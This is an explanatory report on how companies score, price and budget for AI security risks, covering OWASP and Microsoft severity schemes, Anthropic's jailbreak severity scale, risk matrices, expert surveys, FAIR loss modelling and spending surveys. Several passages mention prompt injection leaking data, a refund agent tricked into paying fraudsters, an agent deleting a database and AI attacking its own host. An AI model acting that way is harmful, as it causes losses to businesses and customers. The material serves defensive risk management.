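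The formula handles unreliable attacks strangely, though, because unpredictable behaviour adds to the score. If the attack worked on the assistant in exactly the same way every time, the assistant would lose the point for unpredictability and its score would also fall to 6.3, so the most dependable attack would rank below an erratic one. OWASP presumably wants to reflect the difficulty of controlling a system whose behaviour varies, which is a real problem, but the formula still leaves out the attack's success rate.

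A ranking also has to separate urgent problems from less urgent ones. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS rates three as Critical, three as High, three as Medium and one as Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP advises users to treat all scores within a band as equal, so an agent that shuts off a city's water (9.2) ties with a deepfake used to extort a chief executive (9.3). All ten examples assume the company has no effective safeguards, so scores in real assessments should vary more. With strong safeguards, the highest-scoring examples would drop to Medium.

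The choice of mitigation factor can therefore change a severe flaw's score more than all ten agent factors combined. For a flaw that starts at 9.4, the agent factors can add at most 0.6 points, while judging the safeguards strong removes about a third of the total. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier a provisional figure that its contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report results.

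OWASP also warns against averaging the scores, because they only rank flaws, and the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. But its own formula adds and multiplies CVSS scores as though the steps were equal, so a decimal place in the result isn't evidence of precision. The project is drafting a decision tree to use alongside the scores. US officials already use one to classify ordinary flaws. For EchoLeak, they recorded three answers that a manager can understand more easily than a score of 9.3: nobody was known to have exploited it, an attacker could automate it, and its technical impact was total.

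### What suppliers count as a security flaw

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a simpler approach, which added AI to the classes the company uses to sort reports from outside researchers. The classification depends mainly on the consequence of a flaw. A prompt injection that steals another user's data, or acts with that user's privileges, is Critical if it requires no action from the victim and Important if the victim has to click. EchoLeak needed no click, so it belongs in the top class, which is consistent with the 9.3 Microsoft gave it.

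If a prompt injection only changes what the model writes, Microsoft calls it a content-related issue and assesses it under separate principles for responsible AI. Microsoft treats extracting the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, as out of scope. It rates working out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data as Moderate at most, and copying a confidential model as Critical.

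These classes suit a company that sells software to many customers who must be protected from one another. They are less helpful when a customer tricks a shop's AI refund agent into paying them, because the shop loses money but no other user loses data or privileges, and the table has no obvious row for that kind of loss.

Google and OpenAI make a similar distinction in their public bug bounties, which reward reports of hijacks that leak data or take harmful actions but exclude ordinary jailbreaks. Anthropic does want reports of some jailbreaks. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report flaws, for techniques that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Like Microsoft, it isn't interested in reports about system prompts, and it publishes its own.

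To grade the reports, Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it gets a zero and the scoring stops. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower.

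The first question makes severity depend on the date. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when the draft assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak rates CJS-0. This is a sensible way for a developer to judge danger to the world, and it could settle arguments with governments about which jailbreaks matter. It is little use to a shop, because a jailbreak that gives criminals no new abilities might still get people refunds they aren't owed.

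### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

A severity score covers only part of a risk, so companies often combine severity with likelihood in a matrix, with likelihood on one side, impact on the other, and a colour or number in each cell. The method is quick and puts wrong answers from an AI on the same scale as ransomware. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed scoring system for AI, also starts by multiplying likelihood by impact, and its 29 groups of weaknesses come from more than 1,200 entries in the AI Incident Database. But counts of these entries, like other incident counts, are a poor guide to likelihood.

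Louis Anthony Cox criticised the whole approach in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Suppose a company scores likelihood as 1 (low) below 10% a year, 2 (medium) from 10% to 50%, and 3 (high) above that. It scores loss as 1 (low) below $100,000, 2 (medium) up to $1 million, and 3 (high) above that, then multiplies the two scores.

| | AI agent pays a batch of invoices twice | Ransomware stops the warehouse |
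|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 12% (medium, 2) | 9% (low, 1) |
| Loss | $120,000 (medium, 2) | $5 million (high, 3) |
| Matrix score | 4 | 3 |
| Chance × loss | $14,400 | $450,000 |

The matrix ranks the double payment first, although the expected loss from ransomware is about 31 times as large. Raising the estimated chance of ransomware from 9% to 10% would increase its score to 6 and reverse the order, yet few companies can estimate that chance to within one percentage point. The same bands could also rank a serious AI risk below a trivial conventional one.

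The trouble comes from the width of the bands, which give losses of $120,000 and $900,000 the same number, and likewise likelihoods of 12% and 45%. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. Matrices do worst when frequent events cause small losses and rare events cause large ones, and then they can be less reliable than choosing at random. Security risks often follow that pattern. For example, a chatbot gives wrong answers every day that each cause a small loss, while a large breach may come once in decades.

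A matrix also hides how uncertain an estimate is. If a manager thinks the chance that an agent will delete a database is somewhere between 2% and 40% a year, the risk may still appear in the register as "medium", the same rating as a risk with twenty years of records. Writing the range beside the colour takes little effort and lets later readers see that they shouldn't rely on the rank. The matrix can still help a committee set aside risks that are unlikely and would cost little.

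### Asking experts about the likelihood

Companies that lack data can ask experts. The largest recent attempt, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Each expert rates the risks anonymously and gives reasons, then sees the other experts' answers and may change the rating. Anonymity should stop people from deferring to the most eminent expert, and exchanging reasons can clear up disagreements that come from reading a question differently.

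The experts rated the severity of 24 risks on a five-point scale. The top level, catastrophic, meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the five most severe risks were dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competitive dynamics (developers racing one another), weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. The experts gave dangerous capabilities an average severity of 3.49 and a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, and competitive dynamics the same severity and a 16.6% chance.

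Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With practical safeguards, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. False information was no longer in that group, so the experts evidently thought safeguards would help with it. Even so, they gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance.

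These numbers are very high. If the risks were independent, 18 with a 10% chance and six with a 5% chance would make at least one catastrophe within five years about 89% likely. They aren't independent, so the total could be much lower. Saeri and colleagues point out, for example, that an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under two headings. This overlap is a reason not to add the percentages together or copy them into a risk register. Saeri and colleagues also describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies, and note that small changes to the wording of the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

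The study also concerned harm to society, while a company's risk register records harm to that company. A retailer can't fix a race between AI developers, and "false information" here means something far larger than a wrong returns policy. The results on exposure are more useful to a company. The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors, and thought AI users and the public were more exposed than the developers and governments with most responsibility for the risks. A bank could reasonably take that as a reason to check what its AI suppliers have promised. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the research and reviewed its design, but did not influence the collection or analysis of the data.

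### When importance and value for money disagree

Companies and governments also have to decide which work to fund. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) presents an agenda based on structured interviews with more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society, followed by an expert workshop. Participants scored possible projects separately for importance and cost-effectiveness, and the two rankings differ sharply.

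| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 1st | Outside the top six |
| Sharing information about threats and incidents | 2nd | 6th |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 3rd | Outside the top six |
| Risk management framework for agents | 10th | 4th |
| Public collection of AI security guidance | Outside the top ten | 1st |
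| Specifications for top-tier red teaming | Outside the top ten | 2nd |
| Plans for responding to AI incidents | Outside the top ten | 3rd |
| Studying how an AI system might attack its own host | Outside the top ten | 5th |

Four of the six most cost-effective projects don't appear among the ten most important. The project ranked most important needs a national government and might take years, while a few people could start assembling a collection of guidance next week. Neither list is wrong, because a project that prevents a little harm for very little money can deserve funding before one that might prevent much more at enormous cost.

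Some of the authors would profit from the recommendations, because three work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and security assessments, and another co-founded a start-up that makes tools for overseeing agents. The participants chose and ranked the priorities, but Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The research organisation RAND told its independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for signs of bias. That is a better safeguard than most vendor research has, but the high rank for red-teaming specifications still deserves some caution.

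Many of the projects are also too large for an ordinary company, such as designing tamper-proof hardware to protect AI models (8th for importance). Sharing incident reports and managing the risks of agents are the two that did well on both measures, and a company can do some of each. The lower value for money of permission frameworks shouldn't deter a company from restricting its own agents. Gekker and colleagues asked about a big undertaking, structured frameworks for managing and auditing what agents do in outside systems. A company with one agent may need only an afternoon to remove its permission to delete files.

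## How is an AI risk expressed in money and compared with other spending?

A shop with a limited budget can't use severity scores to choose between repairing its refund agent and improving its defences against ransomware. It needs to know what each problem costs in an average year and how much of that cost each fix would remove. Some companies estimate these amounts with Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, which splits a risk into parts that people can estimate separately. According to *Case Study*, published by ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, the telecoms company Swisscom began using FAIR after its security team found several flaws in colour-coded ratings. The ratings were open to bias, nobody could be sure what "red" or "high" meant, and the person choosing the colour might not have defined the risk first.

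### The parts of a loss

The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". The analyst first describes one specific way of losing money, then estimates three quantities:

- **Threat event frequency:** how many times a year somebody or something acts in a way that could cause the loss.
- **Susceptibility:** the chance that such an action does cause it.
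- **Loss magnitude:** what each loss costs.

Multiplying all three gives the expected annual loss. The threat can be a criminal, an accident or a piece of technology, so the method also covers AI failures. For the shop's old chatbot, 2,400 wrong answers a year × a 25% chance of a refund × $60 gives its annual loss of $36,000.

FAIR also lets analysts estimate susceptibility in more detail by ranking the attackers' skill as a percentile of all attackers and comparing it with the strength of the defences. If the defences stop everyone up to the 90th percentile, anyone above that should always succeed. This describes language models poorly, because the same message may fail 47 times and succeed three times. But the institute lets analysts skip this more detailed estimate and use a red team's attack success rate directly as the susceptibility.

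The institute sorts losses into six forms: lost productivity, the cost of responding, the cost of replacing what was lost, fines and judgments, damage to reputation, and loss of competitive advantage. It also separates primary losses, which follow directly from the event, from secondary losses, which depend on how customers, regulators and other outsiders react. Secondary losses don't always happen, so the analyst estimates their probability too.

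### Pricing the refund agent

The shop's red team got three refunds in 50 trials, a success rate of 6%. The agent can refund at most $200 at a time, so if twenty dishonest customers a year each tried once, the shop would lose about $240, too little to justify an expensive control. The team therefore estimates the cost of a worse case, in which organised fraudsters with many accounts find a message that works and reuse it until somebody notices. All the figures are invented.

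A successful fraud costs the shop $200,000 for 1,000 refunds, $20,000 for an investigation and $10,000 for staff to handle refunds by hand while the agent is off. There is also a 20% chance that the shop's payment company will impose a $100,000 penalty, which adds $20,000 on average. The total is $250,000.

Suppose that each year twenty groups of fraudsters send one message each. The expected annual loss is 20 × 6% × $250,000, or $300,000. For $90,000 a year, the shop can make its payment system check that the warehouse has received the goods. This cuts the success rate by 70%, though some fraudsters will still get through by claiming that a parcel was lost.

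The shop also has a 10% chance each year of a ransomware attack that would cost $5 million. It already keeps backups and trains its staff, so a further $150,000 of protection would reduce the expected loss by only 20%.

| | Refund agent | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Annual cost of the control | $90,000 | $150,000 |
| Reduction in loss | 70% | 20% |
| Annual saving | $210,000 | $100,000 |
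| Saving minus cost | $120,000 | −$50,000 |
| Saving per dollar spent | $2.33 | $0.67 |

The shop should spend its next dollar on a control for the refund agent, even though ransomware is the larger risk. A CISO who only ranked the two expected losses would have bought the wrong control. The result depends on what the shop has already bought, since the first backup system would probably have saved far more per dollar than either control.

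The shop could also switch the agent off. Even with the control, the agent costs $90,000 in remaining fraud and $90,000 for the control. If the agent saves less than $180,000 a year in wages and other costs, the shop would do better without it.

### Ranges instead of single figures

Nobody knows exactly how many groups will try, so FAIR analysts normally enter a range for each quantity and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the loss for one simulated year, and repeats this thousands of times. In one run it might draw 12 attempts and a 9% success rate, which happen to produce one fraud costing $180,000. In the next it might draw 31 attempts and a 4% success rate, which happen to produce two frauds costing a total of $530,000.

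The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) lists several ways to report simulated losses: the average, the most likely value, the smallest and largest losses, and loss exceedance, the chance of losing more than a given sum.

The choice matters to the shop. With exactly twenty independent fraud attempts a year, each with a 6% chance of success, it would suffer no successful fraud in about 29% of years, one in 37%, two in 22%, and three or more in 12%. Its chance of losing more than $1 million to refund fraud in a year is about 2%, while its chance of losing $5 million to ransomware is 10%. If a $5 million loss would bankrupt the shop and destroy a business worth $20 million, a control that cut the chance of a ransomware attack from 10% to 8% would save $400,000 a year on average and be well worth $150,000.

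### What another test is worth

After 50 trials, the true success rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, and the case for the refund control differs greatly between those two rates.

| True success rate | Expected annual loss | Control saves | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50,000 | $35,000 | −$55,000 |
| 6% | $300,000 | $210,000 | $120,000 |
| 17% | $850,000 | $595,000 | $505,000 |

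The control pays for itself if the true rate is above about 2.6%. A CISO who presented only the middle row would hide a real chance of wasting money, so it seems natural to ask for more testing first.

The shop can calculate the most that such a test could be worth. Suppose its managers think there is a 20% chance that the true rate is 1%, a 60% chance that it is 6%, and a 20% chance that it is 17%. On these odds they should buy the control, for an average gain of $162,000 in the first year. Learning the true rate would change their decision only if it were 1%, in which case they would avoid a $55,000 loss. The chance of that is 20%, so knowing the true rate is worth $11,000. A real test would be worth less because it would leave some doubt. Forrester's 2025 price for even basic automated red teaming was $25,000.

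Those odds probably overstate the value of the test. If the managers instead start by treating every success rate as equally likely, then update on three refunds in 50 trials, they get only about a 4% chance that the control won't pay for itself. Knowing the exact rate would then be worth less than $1,000. Waiting would also cost the shop an average of $10,000 a month in net savings at the 6% rate.

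Further testing is worth much more when the decision is close. If the control cost $250,000 instead of $90,000 and the odds stayed at 20-60-20, the shop would gain almost nothing on average by buying it, but knowing the true rate would be worth about $67,000.

The shop should worry more about its guess of twenty attempts a year. Suppose the true number is equally likely to be 5 or 35. At 5 attempts and a 6% success rate, the control costs $37,500 more than it saves, so finding out which number is right would be worth up to $18,750. More red teaming can't show how often attempts occur. Searching the agent's old conversations for failed attempts might, and would probably cost less.

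### The FAIR Institute's version for AI

The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* applies the method to generative AI under the name FAIR-AIR. It begins with five sources of risk: shadow AI, building one's own model, hosting software on a language model, using a model managed by a supplier, and active cyberattacks. The last seems to mean AI-enabled attacks, since the playbook's example of a risk driver is how often employees click on phishing links. Analysts then describe specific scenarios, estimate their cost, compare ways of treating them and make a decision. In one example, there is a 5% chance that employees will leak sensitive information through a chatbot in the next year, at a cost of $5 million, which gives an expected annual loss of $250,000.

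The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* adds a screening rule from Meta. An agent should have no more than two of three properties: it handles untrustworthy input, can reach sensitive systems or data, and can change things or communicate with outsiders. The shop's refund agent has all three, so under the rule it needs a person's approval or another reliable check before it acts. The warehouse scan is such a check for ordinary returns.

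The article's main example is an agent that scans 500 suppliers a day for security problems and emails them its findings. The institute assumes that 0.5% of scans produce a badly wrong email, perhaps one that reads like blackmail, and that each such email costs $50,000 to $250,000 in legal fees and settlements. It estimates an annual loss of $6 million to $12 million.

The article miscalculates the number of bad emails as 2.5 a week, when 0.5% of 500 is 2.5 a day. That makes 625 bad emails over 250 working days, and a loss of $31 million to $156 million. A less obvious problem is that the article assumes every bad email leads to a legal bill. If only one in a hundred did, the annual loss would be about $300,000 to $1.6 million.

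The institute recommends $80,000 of controls, including human approval of each email, and calculates a return of nearly 150 times their cost. With the lower estimate, the return would be roughly 4 to 20 times their cost if the controls removed nearly all the loss. The company should still buy them, so a very rough estimate was good enough for this decision, but it would be a bad basis for telling a board how much the company stands to lose.

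The most common complaint about FAIR is that its inputs are invented. Some critics regard its results as "still guesswork", according to *Modelling cyber risk*, a Risk.net article about banks. They have a point, especially about AI, because so few companies have any record of AI losses. But the colours on a risk matrix also come from guesses, and FAIR states its guesses as numbers, so other people can check the calculation.

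AI systems vary so much that standard measurements may miss the harm. In remarks published by the FAIR Institute, Martin Stanley of NIST warned against measuring AI risks in one way in every context. The institute replied that FAIR suits such systems because analysts work with individual scenarios and express the results as ranges. However, those ranges show uncertainty only about scenarios that someone has thought of.

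### The 37% ceiling

FAIR helps a company compare particular controls. In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked a more general question: how much should a company spend to protect a set of information? *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains their model. A company starts with a chance *v* of a breach that would cost *L*, so its expected loss is *vL*. If it spends an extra sum *z*, the chance of a breach falls to *S(z)*. It should choose *z* to make this as large as possible:

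Net benefit = (*v* − *S(z)*) × *L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that the company knows all these quantities, that each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before, and that no amount of money brings the chance to zero. The company should keep spending until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar. For two broad families of *S(z)*, they proved that it should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of its expected loss. Mathematicians later extended the proof to any case in which the percentage of the remaining risk removed by each extra dollar never increases.

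Suppose the refund agent's $300,000 expected loss falls smoothly as spending rises, with the first $75,000 halving it to $150,000 and the next $75,000 reducing it to $100,000. That second $75,000 saves only $50,000, less than it costs. On this curve the shop should stop at exactly $75,000, which is 25% of the expected loss and well below the ceiling of about $110,000.

A company can misuse the 37% ceiling by treating it as a target. The ransomware control costs only 30% of the expected loss, yet it loses money. The shop also shouldn't automatically reject every control above the ceiling, because the proof assumes that spending can be increased a little at a time, and some controls, such as the warehouse check, can't be bought in parts. If such a control cost $150,000 and removed the whole $300,000 expected loss, the shop should buy it even though it costs 50% of that loss.

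The model also supports the idea that the biggest risk may not deserve the most money. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives the example of an imaginary appliance maker with two databases, each of which would cost $100 million to lose. One has a 20% chance of a breach and the other 80%. The company spends $4 million on the first and $3 million on the second, because early spending on the more vulnerable database leaves little risk to remove.

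Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as constant. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends their work to attacks that come in bursts. If someone posted a working message on a forum, the shop could easily face such a burst, and a whole year's attempts might arrive in a weekend.

### Attackers who try again

Ebel and Mitra (2022) make a more serious criticism in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*. In their model, the attacker also decides how much to spend. Each attempt has a cost, a success brings a known gain, and the attacker keeps trying as long as another attempt seems worthwhile. The company knows this and chooses its defences first.

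In their model, the company often does best to spend either enough to make attacks unprofitable or nothing at all. A partial defence can be a poor compromise because attackers make the most attempts against moderately vulnerable systems. The best amount to spend can far exceed Gordon and Loeb's 37% and approach the full loss from a breach.

This undermines the shop's calculation, which assumed that fraudsters give up after one message. If each group tried twenty times, with an independent 6% chance each time, 71% of the groups would succeed and the expected annual loss would be about $3.5 million.

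Under Ebel and Mitra's formula, a fraudster who can gain $200,000, spends $10 on each attempt and succeeds 6% of the time would plan for about 115 attempts. That gives a 99.9% chance of at least one success. If the control cuts the success rate to 1.8%, the fraudster would plan for about 325 attempts, and the chance of at least one success would fall only to 99.7%. The control costs the shop $90,000 and adds $2,100 to the fraudster's planned spending.

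Real attempts aren't independent, so the shop's position is probably better than that. Still, it should look for controls that still work after repeated attempts. It could block an account after a few suspicious messages, which makes each attempt more expensive. Or it could stop all automatic refunds after 100 unusual ones, which would limit those refunds to $20,000 however the fraudster got in.

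Hallucinations don't respond to defences in this way. If better instructions cut the agent's wrong answers by 70%, customers won't start asking three times as many questions. The simpler calculation is therefore more reliable for AI failures than for attacks on AI, provided the company can count the errors.

### When better AI costs more to protect

Gordon and Loeb also take a company's vulnerability as given, although a company that installs an agent has chosen some of its own vulnerability. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, the economist Sukwoong Choi models a company that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security at the same time. Its profit is:

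(*C* + *R*)*A* − *A*²/2 − [*A* ÷ (*A* + *D*)] × *LCA* − *D*

Here *A* is how widely the company uses AI, *D* is its security spending, *C* is the AI's capability, *R* is how ready the company is to use it, and *L* is how costly a breach would be. The first two terms give the productivity gain minus the cost of reorganising work. The third is the expected loss from breaches. Wider use gives attackers more ways in, and security spending offsets this. Choi assumes that companies give more capable AI more access and authority, which makes a breach worse.

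When *LC* is greater than 1, the company does best to spend √(*LC*) − 1 on security for each unit of AI it uses, so better AI needs more protection per unit. How widely it should use AI is then *C* + *R* + 1 − 2√(*LC*). If *L* is above 1, this amount falls as capability rises, until *C* reaches *L*, and only then starts to rise. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. With his values for healthcare, where *L* and *R* are both 2, the formulas give these results in arbitrary units:

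| AI capability | Use of AI | Security spending | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.40 |

A hospital with weak controls would therefore lose value by upgrading from the first system to the second, although the third would be better than either. A CISO could use the same reasoning to argue that the budget for an AI upgrade should include its security costs from the start.

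The paradox disappears if the hospital gives the better system no more access than the old one. Choi therefore distinguishes everyday security spending, such as monitoring, from restrictions on what a system can reach. Restrictions reduce *L*, and once *L* falls below 1, more capable AI is always worth using more widely.

The table provides little information about real hospitals. Choi set *L* by dividing each industry's average breach cost by the global average of $4.88 million in IBM's 2024 figures, which puts healthcare at 2 and retail at 0.71. Choi acknowledges that setting the global average to 1 is arbitrary. If he had set healthcare to 1 instead, none of his four industries would have shown the paradox. In his model, the attackers are also passive, and the company can't use AI to improve its own defences.

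### One supplier and many customers

Even a correct estimate of one company's losses does not measure the risk that thousands of companies will lose money at once because they depend on the same AI supplier. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance a year of losing $250,000 to a faulty model. Their expected losses total $2.5 million a year. If the faults are independent, about ten shops suffer one in a typical year. If all the shops use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, they lose nothing in most years and $250 million in the year it fails.

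There is a 90% chance that ten years would pass without such a failure, and anyone who looked at the record would then conclude that the risk was negligible. Each shop might also lose more than $250,000, because they would all need the same investigators and replacement software in the same week.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that collecting more incident data may not solve this problem. An attacker who wants to cause a systemic failure has good reason to avoid small incidents that would reveal the method. The data therefore come from other attackers, and may contain nothing from the most dangerous one before the systemic failure occurs. The paper models a single rational attacker, but an accidental fault in a shared AI model could be just as absent from past records.

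The FAIR Institute has begun to cover dependence on suppliers. Its *Navigating the New Frontier* puts companies that provide language models in the top tier of suppliers to assess. *AI Is Rewriting Cyber Risk* (2026), its report on its June summit in London, lists concentration among the exposures that companies should monitor. A company can ask what it would do if its model were unavailable or unsafe for a week, but putting a price on that risk is much harder.

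### Losses that other people bear

The FAIR Institute explains that FAIR analysts must decide at the start whose loss they are counting. In a company's risk register, it is normally the company's own, so harm to a customer counts only if it leads to a complaint, a lawsuit, a fine or lost business. For example, if a shop's AI agent wrongly tells a customer that she can no longer return a $60 coat, and she believes it and keeps the coat, she loses $60 while the shop may even record a small gain.

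Gordon and Loeb later extended their model to include such harm. If the refund agent's faults cost the shop $300,000 a year and its customers another $200,000, the 37% ceiling on spending is about $184,000 for society, compared with $110,000 for the shop alone. The shop has no financial reason to spend the difference unless somebody makes it pay for the customers' losses.

Choi finds a similar gap. In his healthcare example, outsiders lose $1.50 for every dollar that the company loses in a breach. The company would choose to use one unit of AI, but a regulator who could limit its use of AI and not control its security spending would allow none. Choi invented the $1.50 figure, so the example doesn't justify banning AI from hospitals, but it shows how much the best level of AI use for a company can differ from the best level for its patients.

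### Whether the numbers help anyone decide

Some practitioners think this kind of modelling wastes time. CISO Series' *The Difference with AI Red Teaming is We Added the Word AI*, a summary of a podcast for security executives, says frameworks and simulations can "paralyze conversations", as teams spend months or years debating their assumptions while the business moves on. It recommends aiming for useful figures rather than precise ones, and taking more of them from outside the company, for example from cyber insurance claims.

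This seems right for the shop. It could settle the $90,000 decision in an afternoon by asking whether the success rate is likely to be above 2.6%, whether at least nine groups of fraudsters will try each year, and whether they will keep trying. It doesn't need to know whether the true rate is 6% or 7%. Insurers have paid for many ransomware attacks, so claims data can supply that side of the comparison. The data will be less help with refund agents, which are new, and with small errors that no company would claim for.

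A risk expressed in money may also hold a board's attention better than one rated by colour. A panellist at the FAIR Institute's London summit, who already favoured the method, said that boards don't know what to do with red, yellow or green, but that the conversation changes when they hear a sum in pounds, euros or dollars.

The FAIR Institute's *2026 State of Cyber Risk Management Report* (2026) presents a survey of 400 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 27% said their organisations used FAIR or something similar, and another 31% said they planned to. Respondents could choose up to three business results that cyber risk management had contributed to most. Among those who considered themselves very successful with FAIR, 52% chose greater risk reduction, compared with 35% of all respondents. But 29% of both groups chose better use of the security budget, and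 only 16% of all respondents chose help with justifying that budget.

The sponsors included SAFE, which sells software for this kind of analysis, and respondents judged their own success. Respondents could also pick at most three answers, so anyone who picked risk reduction had fewer picks left for spending. Even so, the survey didn't show the budget advantage one would expect from a method that puts risks into dollars.

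## How much do companies spend on securing AI, and who decides?

Most companies seem to pay for AI security mainly from existing budgets, and the amounts look small. The 2026 surveys don't support a more exact estimate, because many count tools that protect a company's own AI together with AI tools that defend everything else. Nearly every survey sponsor also sells security products or advice to the kind of people it surveyed.

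### The sums involved

The most specific figure comes from the IANS survey of about 500 US security executives, in which "AI security tooling" took 3% of the average security budget, Lagonsin reports. According to Jones, security budgets ranged from about $1 million a year at companies with revenue of up to $100 million to more than $30 million at those with revenue above $10 billion. If the 3% held at both ends, AI security tooling would get $30,000 a year at the smaller company and about $900,000 at the larger one. The $90,000 warehouse check for the shop's refund agent would use up three years of that spending at the smaller company.

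The 3% could overstate what companies spend to secure AI, because "AI security tooling" can also mean security tools that use AI. It could also be too low, because it leaves out staff costs, such as the pay of an employee who spends a week cutting back an agent's permissions.

KPMG's *2026 Cybersecurity & Technology Risk Survey* gives a much larger share. Its 310 respondents were all security leaders at US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, and nearly 70% of them put more than 11% of their cybersecurity budget into "AI-related initiatives". That phrase could cover any kind of AI spending, including a threat-detection product that recently added an AI feature.

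KPMG's respondents also expected unusually large team growth, with 74% predicting an increase of more than 11%. By comparison, RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) found that only 35% of CISOs in retail and hospitality planned to add any full-time staff. RH-ISAC, a group through which shops, hotels and restaurants share information about threats, worked with IANS to survey more than 200 CISOs.

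The research firm Gartner forecasts that the world market for securing AI will reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027, up 68.7% from about $2.8 billion in 2026. *Global market for securing AI likely to reach $4.8 billion in 2027* (2026) reports the forecast and comes from IANS, an Indian news agency unrelated to the research firm of the same name. The 2026 figure is calculated from the forecast growth rate.

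### Which surveys are about securing AI?

The 69% of IANS respondents who picked AI as a use for new money probably meant using AI for defence, as Lagonsin's wording suggests. Other popular choices were automating security operations (51%) and improving identity and access management (39%), according to Muncaster. The survey also found that 91% of the executives thought AI would make their security teams more productive within a year, a benefit that protecting a chatbot wouldn't normally bring.

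For its *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries between May and July. Half of the security leaders named attacks on AI systems among the threats they were least prepared for, ahead of cloud threats (40%), breaches at suppliers and other third parties (34%) and ransomware (33%).

Muncaster (2026), in *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, puts the share at 52%. In PwC's own account, that figure comes from a separate list of "AI-enabled attacks", from which security and risk leaders chose "adversarial attacks" about as often as data poisoning (52%) and autonomous botnets, or networks of hijacked computers (53%). Adversarial attacks and data poisoning usually mean attacks on AI, so PwC's list mixes attacks that use AI with attacks on AI.

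Neither figure shows that attacks on AI are the larger danger. A company can be badly prepared for something that rarely happens, and ransomware may rank lower because companies have prepared for it for years.

In PwC's survey, 58% of security leaders placed AI among their top five cyber budget priorities, which could refer to any of the three kinds of spending. A separate question, about what was influencing spending priorities for the coming year, listed two AI concerns separately. Respondents chose AI-enabled attacks (46%) and securing AI and autonomous agents (45%) about equally often, but data protection and trust ranked first at 51%.

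This figure doesn't establish a surge since PwC's previous edition, in which 36% of executives ranked AI as a priority, because the two aren't directly comparable. SC Media's *AI-based security among top budget priorities* reports that the 36% were business and technology executives who put AI in their top three. The newer figure covers security leaders who put it in their top five, which is easier to make. The leading use for AI in the earlier edition was threat hunting, so "AI" there mostly meant defence.

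Thales (2026) asked more directly about protecting AI. The company, which sells encryption and other data-security products, commissioned S&P Global's 451 Research to survey 3,120 security and IT professionals in 20 countries. "Security for AI" came second among their spending priorities, after cloud security, and about a quarter put it in their top three. Only 227 respondents (7%) ranked it first, while 300 gave first place to identity and access management, which finished third overall.

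In a survey of 517 security leaders by the research firm ETR (2026), protecting language models and generative AI overtook cloud security to rank first, the reverse of the order in the Thales survey. ETR's respondents included executives from some of the world's largest companies, while about 80% of Thales's worked at organisations with revenue below $1 billion. Large companies may have more AI to protect, and the two surveys probably also worded their options differently.

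In the *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) by ISG, a technology and outsourcing advisory firm, 58% of 201 senior decision-makers considered their security budgets insufficient for "AI-related risks". That phrase could cover both voice-cloning fraud and faulty chatbots, and department heads rarely say in surveys that they have enough money.

Other findings are easier to assign to one kind of spending. EY (2026) surveyed 500 senior security leaders and expects AI solutions to take a significantly larger share of cybersecurity budgets, mainly for defence against AI-enabled threats. Holmes, in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*, reports that large companies have raised planned spending on monitoring how employees use AI, which helps to control shadow AI, and on AI models that find software flaws, which are a defensive tool.

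| Survey | Finding | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | 50% poorly prepared for attacks on AI systems | Securing AI |
| PwC | 45% say securing AI and agents influences spending | Securing AI |
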